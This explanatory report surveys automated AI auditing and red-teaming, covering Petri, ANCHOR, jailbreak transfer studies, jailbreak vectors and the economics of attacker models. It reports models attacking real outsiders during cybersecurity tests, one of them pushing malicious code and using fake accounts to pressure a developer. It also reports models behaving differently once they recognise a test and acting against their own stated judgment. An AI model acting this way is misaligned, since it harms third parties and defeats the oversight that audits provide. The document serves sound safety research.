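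Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the tests harder for the target model to recognise. Anthropic says a later version can give the target the same instructions and surrounding software as a real product. That version also incorporates Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri covers a wider range. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that it is independent of any AI developer.

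One use of Petri followed an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

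In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the institute's own version of Petri to test whether other models would do the same. They created 100 simulated exercises, each with a permitted target, and ran every model on each exercise several times. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

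| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The same auditor and scenarios exposed the same kind of failure in models from two developers, but the rates alone are misleading. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may be too low.

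Opus 5 was the auditor, the classifier of the results and one of the eight targets, which may have affected the comparison. The researchers also knew what to look for, because people had already discovered the failure in the July incident. The study therefore shows that Petri can measure a known failure in other models, but not that it would have found this one without being told what to look for.

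### ANCHOR's criticism of helpful auditors

Petri and Bloom mostly look for subtle misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, argue that both tools underestimate how much help a determined criminal could get. They say the tools' auditor models are not persistent or deceptive enough to play such a user, and may refuse to take part in tests of catastrophic misuse.

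Song and Qi trained an auditor to behave like a manipulative user and gave it tasks based on crimes in US court records. It targeted agents that write code and operate software, with a language model simulating the software. When an agent refused, the auditor could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The agents often refused direct requests, but against the auditor the refusal rate fell to 0% for all eight leading models tested.

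The auditor could keep going after a refusal, so that figure is comparable to success after many attempts and does not mean that these agents comply with most criminal requests. ANCHOR is closer to a trained attacker than to an open-ended auditor, because its tasks specify the harm in advance. But its criticism also applies to open-ended audits, which cannot reveal how a target would respond to a scenario that the auditor will not act out.

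### Implanted and natural behaviours

Researchers implant behaviours in a model so that they know the right answer and can score the auditor. Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that implanting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's representations, while a natural behaviour might be more diffuse. An implanted behaviour can also leave traces that a natural one would not, such as the invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

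Natural behaviours may sometimes be easier to find, since developers don't usually train models to hide their faults. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an automated auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. The person identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. This is useful evidence about false accusations, but two harmless models are too few to estimate a rate.

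Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody implanted. Anthropic's third agent uncovered the "spiritual bliss" state described in the report released with Claude 4. However, nobody can calculate a success rate for finding such behaviours, because there is no complete list of a real model's faults.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is in a test, which can bias an audit in either direction. If it believes the people and systems around it are simulated, it may do things it would avoid in the real world, and the audit will overestimate the danger. The audit will underestimate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it realises someone is testing its conduct.

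In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not apply to real exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such attacks as important evidence, because models can be wrong about what is simulated. Mythos 5, for example, had described the real person it attacked as a simulated character.

To study that mistake, the researchers replayed the incident in simulation. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was outside its task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued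 in three of 25 runs.

An auditor that relied on the model's answers would have reported that the model would not attack. Five other models also often continued in situations where their answers indicated that an attack would harm a real person, although rewording the question reduced or eliminated the discrepancy for some of them.

The second problem makes the newer Claude models hard to assess. They attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model acts as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition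 explains the drop.

An auditor can become less reliable on a new model even if the model's behaviour is no harder to provoke. This failure can be harder to notice than that of an old jailbreak, which produces a visible refusal, because a model that recognises an audit may behave exactly as a safe model would.

To make audits more realistic, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, its scenarios then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which targets cheated did not change significantly. The less realistic audits may already have been accurate enough for this behaviour, or the more realistic ones may still have been too easy to recognise as tests.

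Another project, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, tripled the win rate in such comparisons, and models mentioned tests unprompted much less often. The second result is harder to interpret, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. A stronger check would compare how a model behaves in audits with how it behaves in similar real work, using failures mild enough for developers to observe safely.

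## Does transfer show that models share the same weaknesses?

When an attack made on one company's model also works on another's, people often conclude that the two models share a weakness. If so, one repair might protect both, and a company gains less safety by having one model check the other. The argument has three premises:

1. An attack made on model A works on model B.
2. B does not fail under almost any attack.
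3. The judge scored the replies correctly.

The conclusion is that A and B share a weakness.

### Testing the premises

The first premise can be false if the attack did not really come from A. This could have happened in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, because participants could switch freely between models. An attack adjusted to two models may exploit a different weakness in each.

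The second premise affects how much we can infer from a success. In that competition, 53% of the collected attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose unrelated attacks work about that often, and attacks that exploit a shared weakness work 90% of the time. A success on Qwen3 VL then multiplies the odds of a shared weakness by 1.7 (0.9 ÷ 0.53), and a success on Claude Opus 4.5 multiplies them by 36 (0.9 ÷ 0.025).

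A faulty judge can make two models seem to share a weakness that neither has. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested a jailbreak that splits a harmful request into pieces. Automatic judges gave it a success rate of 86% on a Qwen model and 74% on MPT-7B, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that both models often just repeated the request.

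Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, that the attack works for the same reason on both models. Few transfer studies test this. The conclusion also depends on how broadly one defines a weakness. For example, role-play may work on both models, but with different stories.

### Four possible causes

If two models share a weakness, there are at least four possible causes. Each would lead to a different result when researchers change one factor and keep the rest the same.

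| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pre-training data | Separately trained models with the same or different data | Models with the same data fail on more of the same attacks |
| Similar safety training | Copies of one base model with different safety training | The copies fail on different attacks |
| Common descent or distillation | Copies of one trained model, and separate models made from the same data | The copies agree much more |
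| The task itself | Unrelated models with different data and safety training | They still fail on the same attacks |

The task itself can be one cause of transfer. Every chat model has to judge a request from its text, so a request disguised well enough might mislead any of them.

Meade and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models with the same base and found that only the officially trained one resisted most optimised suffixes, which suggests that safety training matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues studied distillation and found that training one model on a second model's harmless answers made the first model's jailbreaks transfer better to the second.

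### A test with 150 models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of sharing a base model from that of sharing pre-training data. They used 75 small base models with 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three models trained on the same collection differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. The resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

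For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation r between the rates at which each prompt avoided a refusal. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, which would lower the correlation even between identical models. They corrected for this with:

r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here ρ_A and ρ_B measure how consistent each model's rates are between the two halves of its replies, adjusted to the full 20 replies. If r is 0.72 and both models have a consistency of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.8.

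In the table, a reliable prompt is one that avoids refusal at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Pairs with the same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not reported |

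Being copies of the same trained model increased agreement between models far more than sharing training data did. Repeating one training run with the same data and seed produced models that correlated with the originals at about 0.84, compared with 0.81 for runs with different seeds. Copies of one trained model therefore agree because they inherit the same network, which repeating the training does not reproduce. The data had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation between models, although that estimate is very uncertain.

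Models that shared neither a run nor data still had a correlation of 0.779, partly because some templates work well and some requests are easy to get answered on all of these models. Chang and colleagues removed these effects from the results for 1,212 prompts, which combined 91 templates with 300 requests. The correlation between copies of one run then exceeded the correlation between separate runs on the same data by 0.53, up from 0.21. A correlation can hardly exceed 1, so separate runs can correlate at no more than about 0.48 after this removal.

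A template may work on all the models because of the task, or because their shared safety training did not cover it. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with different safety data, the gap between copies and separate runs was almost the same. But that gap was measured between models with the same safety training. Comparing copies of one base model across the two sets of safety data would show how much the safety training contributes.

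The results also depend on the judge, which put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%, compared with 28% in the researchers' audit. Copies of one model often give nearly identical replies, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their agreement. Copies still agreed more than separate runs on 1,200 replies that two of the researchers labelled by hand. The difference was 0.16 by their labels and 0.20 by the judge's. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

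### Wrong answers that models have in common

Ordinary mistakes provide evidence from many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one on the website Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

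When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choices among the wrong answers would agree 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them, but near-copies would be expected to agree this closely.

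Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts all the questions and adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, they should agree by chance on 52% of them (0.7 × 0.7 for right answers, plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 for wrong ones). If they agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

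The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the same were true of safety failures, attacks would transfer better as models improved. But answering a science question wrongly is different from failing to refuse a harmful request, and developers whose models are equally good at science can put very different amounts of effort into safeguards. This difference in effort could explain why Transluce's trained attacker did so much better on some leading models than on others.

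### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions

Two models can also fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose each model answers 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%, so we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on half of the questions by chance. But even if their mistakes are independent within each group, this happens on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²).

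Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboards with a statistical model that includes difficulty. Garg was also one of the researchers behind the earlier leaderboard study. The probability that model j answers item i correctly is:

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Including difficulty in the analysis sharply reduced the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

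However, the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model in the data will make the affected questions look hard. The excess agreement among OpenAI's models almost vanished when Jo and colleagues included only those models, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the HELM models share weaknesses beyond what question difficulty explains. On Hugging Face, models grouped by developer and family more than by subject, which they took as evidence of some shared structure.

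The format of a test can also make models' errors agree. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors on each question would be identical.

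A jailbreak that works on two models and hardly any others is better evidence that those two have something particular in common than one that works on nearly every model, which is like a hard question that most models get wrong.

### One mechanism behind many jailbreaks

To learn whether an attack works for the same reason in two cases, researchers have to look inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery did this for different kinds of jailbreak within one model. For each kind, they computed the difference between the model's representations of a harmful request with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the differences over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted that vector from the model's representations while it processed other jailbreaks that had succeeded before.

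The vectors blocked most of these attacks, including kinds that looked nothing alike. For example, a vector made from optimised gibberish suffixes also blocked role-play attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks that still worked, from a starting point of 100%. The averages include each vector's effect on the kind of attack it was made from.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
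|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The harmfulness component comes from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, much like the refusal direction. Removing it made the vectors far less effective on every model except MPT-7B. The researchers conclude that many jailbreaks work partly by making a request register as less harmful and partly through other mechanisms.

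Subtracting a jailbreak vector might stop even a jailbreak that works by a different mechanism, because the subtraction partly amounts to adding a signal of harm, which can make a model refuse even harmless questions. The intervention also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points. Two other results favour a common mechanism. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal on most models, and adding jailbreak vectors caused jailbreaks much more often than adding random vectors. But the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not the most successful.

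MPT-7B shows why the fourth premise matters. One jailbreak, which presents the request as part of a structured list of examples, succeeded on 93% of requests for Vicuna-13B and 99% for MPT-7B. The harmfulness component was important for blocking jailbreaks on Vicuna but made almost no difference on MPT, so the same attack may work through different mechanisms despite the similar success rates. Another possible explanation is that the method failed to isolate MPT's harm signal properly.

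### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target to find hidden information. The fact that models from four developers made the same mistake might suggest that they share a weakness.

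But the tests had a lot in common. In its first report, Anthropic names the testing company Irregular as the partner whose environment was involved. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were told they had no internet access when they did, and that the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes the same overlap of names in Irregular's tests. A person given the same false information might also have attacked the wrong company.

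The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real, so the set-up does not explain everything. The table draws on Google's account and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
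| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but continued in most replays |
| Gemini | Stopped once it determined that the companies were real |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both attacked outsiders, but they gave different reasons and responded to different corrections. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus much less likely to continue. Stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed Mythos's behaviour until a message stated unambiguously that it was real.

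The developers also disagree about what the incidents mean. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, while Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned. Anthropic first described its own cases as closer to operational failures, but changed its assessment after a longer investigation. An equally detailed investigation of Gemini could confirm or overturn Google's view.

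In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so training matters even when the set-up stays the same. There is also some evidence from the UK AISI test, which used a different set-up in which the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 unsanctioned events in that test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. But nobody had told the models how they were allowed to use the internet, so unclear instructions may have contributed to these events.

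The disclosures also omit the number of runs in which each model could reach the internet and left outsiders alone, so nobody can use them to compare failure rates. A better test would give all the developers' models the same simulated exercise in several versions, varying whether the name overlaps and whether the model gets a clear list of permitted targets. If every model attacked outsiders only when the names overlapped, the set-up would be the main cause. If some models attacked outsiders in every version and others never did, the weakness would be specific to those models.

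### What failed transfer leaves open

Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because two models can share a weakness but need different inputs to trigger it. If gibberish suffixes and role-play both lower the same harm signal in one model, then a suffix that fails on a second model may only show that those tokens don't lower the signal there, and a different suffix might.

The Go program Leela Zero rarely lost to the adversary trained against KataGo, but was vulnerable to the same tactic when a person used it. The attacks that GPT-Red tailored to each of nine defenders often failed on the others. The defenders may have separate weaknesses, or they may share one that requires different wording to exploit in each.

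Chang and colleagues' results show that the answer can depend on the measure. In 73% of pairs, two models trained separately on the same data had different best templates. But the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on the other. A tester who tried only the best template could conclude that the models had different weaknesses, but trying the whole tenth would show that they mostly failed on the same prompts.

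A tester could check whether two models have separate weaknesses by searching each one afresh and then trying to repair the weaknesses found. For example, the tester could train model B to resist the kind of attack that broke model A, reworded so that it also works on B. If the tester then searched B again and found that other attacks on it had become much less effective, those attacks probably relied on the same weakness. The tester would also have to check that B still answers harmless requests, since a model that has learned to refuse almost everything would resist those attacks too.

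## The case for and against general-purpose automated auditors

If failure-finding strategies transfer well enough between models, an organisation can build one automated auditor and use it on every model it tests. Supporters argue that new models arrive faster than experts can test them, that skill at finding failures carries over to new targets, and that an organisation can spread the cost of building the auditor over many tests.

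### The shortage of expert time

Google DeepMind (2025) argued for automating the search for weaknesses because searching by hand is slow and inefficient when models change quickly. Anthropic alone released at least five versions of its Opus model in 2026, from 4.6 in February to 5.5 by November. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI added that people cannot write attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a model.

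Experts don't have to start from nothing at each release, though. According to OpenAI, UK AISI has been testing the company's biological safeguards since May 2025, in ongoing work that isn't tied to any one launch. If a developer keeps the same safeguards around successive models, testers who already know those safeguards have less to learn for the next test.

Few testers can get the kind of access OpenAI gave the institute, which took custom work and included unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. Expert tests can also take longer as defences improve. The time the institute's team needed to break a model, for example, rose from minutes to hours. An automated auditor only partly relieves the resulting shortage of expert time, because someone still has to check what it reports.

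### How far search skill carries over

The attacker trained by Yin and colleagues succeeded against six models it had not trained on, but its success rate varied widely between tasks. It had trained only on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub. With ten attempts per case against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 80.0% of GitHub cases, 47.0% of daily-life cases and 15.0% of shopping cases. On AgentDojo, a separate collection of tasks, it succeeded in 29.9% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra, while the untrained attacker succeeded in none.

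All of these tests concern prompt injection, but a general auditor has to find many kinds of failure. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker that kept only about a sixth of its gain when its goals changed. They also assume that anyone using the attacker will already have a way to judge success at each new goal. For flattery or subtle dishonesty, someone would have to build that judge first.

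Even partial transfer can save work, because an attacker that occasionally succeeds against a new model can improve with further training. A general auditor is therefore best treated as a starting point, and its value depends on how much more work is needed to adapt it to the new model.

### When a general auditor pays for itself

Suppose a general auditor costs F to build and a to use on each model, while a separate test costs b per model. After N models, the general auditor has cost F + aN and the separate tests have cost bN. The two are equal when:

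N = F / (b − a)

In a hypothetical example, a general-purpose auditor costs $100,000 to build and $2,000 to run on each model, while a separate test for each model costs $12,000. The auditor saves $10,000 per model, so it pays for itself after ten models.

This assumes that it works on every model as it is. If it works unchanged on only a share t of models, and needs $8,000 of further training on the rest, the average cost per model becomes:

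a = $2,000 + (1 − t) × $8,000

| Models on which the auditor works unchanged | Average cost per model (a) | Models needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 | 10 |
| 50% | $6,000 | 17 |
| 0% | $10,000 | 50 |

If the further training cost $10,000 and every model needed it, the auditor would never pay for itself. It could also become obsolete before it paid for itself, since a company that releases four models a year would take two and a half years to release ten.

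Each setting in which people use a model may also need its own testing. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with no added safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A tester who ran only the coding test would have missed the vulnerability in the graphical interface.

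### What attackers cost to train

Transluce trained its attackers in under 18 hours on two machines, each with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), and also paid to use commercial models. The GPU time was at most 288 hours, which would cost less than $900 at an assumed $3 per hour. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *AutoPI* that, on their own hardware, training an attacker by Yin and colleagues' method would take about 78 GPU-hours. This gives only a lower bound on the total cost, because the original training also used paid models at an unreported cost. GPT-Red took far more computing power, about as much as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. None of these figures includes the researchers' time.

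Low training costs can also weaken the case for a general auditor, because they make separate tests cheaper. One search with *AgenticRed* (2026), which automatically evolves red-teaming programs, costs about $500 to $1,000. If a separate test costs $1,000 and the general auditor costs $200 to run, the auditor saves $800 per model. A $100,000 auditor would then pay for itself after 125 models, and a $900 attacker after two.

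Some direct evidence suggests that training an attacker is worth the compute. Damianakis and Psounis gave several attackers roughly equal computing budgets, including any training, and tested them on Qwen3.6-35B. The trained attacker from Yin and colleagues succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, compared with 68.2% for the best untrained method that used no more compute. But the advantage almost disappeared on Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model. Of 97 scenarios, one ready-made injection succeeded in 4, the trained attacker in 5, and the best untrained methods in 6.

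The formula also leaves out a benefit beyond cheaper testing. OpenAI built GPT-Red partly to produce training data for its next models.

### Two auditors with the same blind spots

An organisation might buy a second auditor to find what the first one misses. Suppose each auditor misses 20% of a model's failures. If their misses are independent, they both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same failures, they both miss 20%, and the second auditor has added nothing. In general, if each misses a share q and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

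q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two auditors each miss 20% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of failures. Out of 1,000 failures, the pair would overlook 120, compared with 40 if their misses were independent. A weaker second auditor can therefore be more useful if its misses are independent of the first's. One that missed 40% of failures would reduce the number overlooked from 120 to 80.

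Real auditors probably fall between the extremes, since language models often make the same mistakes. Damianakis and Psounis roughly measured this for prompt injection. They sorted injections into 34 techniques by how the attacker constructs the text, then counted how many each attacker used to break Qwen3.6-35B. Three existing attackers succeeded with 22, 21 and 21 techniques, but with only 28 different techniques in total.

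The six techniques that all three attackers missed were real weaknesses, because the researchers' own attacker, AutoPI, succeeded with every one of them. All three would have missed about two techniques if their misses had been independent (34 × 12/34 × 13/34 × 13/34 ≈ 1.8), and 12 if their misses had overlapped as much as possible.

AutoPI found the extra techniques by trying every entry on the list in turn, while the other attackers concentrated on what worked most often. More than 99% of the successful injections from Yin and colleagues' attacker included a claim of authority. AutoPI had an advantage in this comparison because it searched with the same list the researchers used for scoring. The researchers also counted only the first success in each scenario, so they may have missed other techniques an attacker could use.

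### Training a model to beat its auditor

Developers often use an auditor's findings to train the next model, which may then learn to resist that auditor and little else. Narrow training can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis recount that when He, Wang and colleagues added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, after Anthropic trained early versions of one of its models to recognise injections in the output of software tools, those versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

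This outcome is avoidable. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 also resisted older attacks written by people, although Yin and colleagues' attacker could still break two models in that family. Variety in the training attacks probably helps. Google DeepMind now rewards its red-teaming system for finding new kinds of manipulation, not for rewording old ones.

An auditor that searches broadly may not fully explore any single technique. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could choose its techniques, but in only 36% when it had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. Developers can guard against such gaps by keeping one auditor out of training and using it only for the final test. It should search differently from the training auditor, or both may miss the same failures.

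### Judges and the cost of review

An auditor that holds thousands of conversations needs an automatic judge, and even a good judge produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations contain a real failure. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will report about 145 cases, of which 45 are real. If it wrongly flags 5%, it will report more than 500, and only about one in twelve will be real.

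Checking 145 reports for half an hour each, at $100 an hour, costs $7,250. Adding this to the $2,000 running cost in the earlier example raises the break-even point from 10 models to 37. This assumes that the separate tests don't need this review because specialists read the replies as they work.

A search can also learn to exploit its judge. In one test described by Wallace and colleagues, the defending model had to avoid emojis and other special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, because the checking program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. They report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

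A better search doesn't make up for a poor judge, and may more quickly find cases that the judge gets wrong. The case for automation is stronger when a program can check the result directly, such as whether an agent sent a file to a stranger. When the judge has to decide whether a reply was deceptive or merely mistaken, more of the money should go to building judges and having people read transcripts.

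### Who should hold a strong attacker

An attacker that works on many companies' models is as useful to a criminal as to a tester. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, says in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* that others could not easily train such an attacker.

Withholding one attacker gives limited protection if others are available. Yin and colleagues, for example, have released theirs. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* shows that ordinary reasoning models can also write effective jailbreaks when given only written instructions. Secrecy makes the most sense while an attacker is clearly stronger than anything public.

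Secrecy also undermines the economic case. If ten organisations shared a $100,000 auditor, each would pay $10,000 and, in the first example, break even after one model instead of ten. Many would never test enough models to recover the cost of building their own.

Owners can let others use an attacker without giving them its weights. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation describes a service that accepts only code and other assets that users own or have permission to test. ITPro reports that OpenAI also planned to give only known partners security access to its latest models. A public institute could run a strong attacker on several developers' models under similar rules. This would spread the cost and make the results comparable, but it would also make the institute an attractive target for theft.

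### Dividing a testing budget

Auditors can replay old attacks on every release because doing so takes few resources, and the results can reveal when a new model is worse than its predecessor. The blog cozypet describes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. On a standing benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7. Good results on old attacks are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle new ones, so replays should take only a small part of the budget.

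A general adaptive auditor can cover many more settings and attempts than people can. It should get most of the computing budget where failures are easy to check and the organisation tests many models. Specialists are more valuable for severe risks, unfamiliar products and failures that the auditor cannot judge. They can also estimate how much the auditor misses. If specialists independently find 20 failures and the auditor finds 16 of them, it misses about 20% of the kinds of failure that specialists find.

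The main developers combine these approaches. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 covers an outside red-teaming benchmark and adaptive attackers in several separately tested settings, including coding. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing. Google (2026) describes pairing automated testing with human experts, who oversee its most advanced systems.

Companies also still pay for outside expertise. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to break leading companies' models. The prize money would pay for three of the auditors in the invented example, but a contest can reveal tactics that no existing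 auditor would try.

Specialists' discoveries can in turn improve automated tools. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute's red team has broken every model it has tested and has now developed an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These statements don't include how the organisation divides its money between automated auditing and specialists. The right split depends on how many models it tests. A developer with frequent releases can justify building its own auditor and using specialists to find the failures it misses. A company that tests one or two models a year would do better to run existing tools and spend the savings on specialists who know its product.
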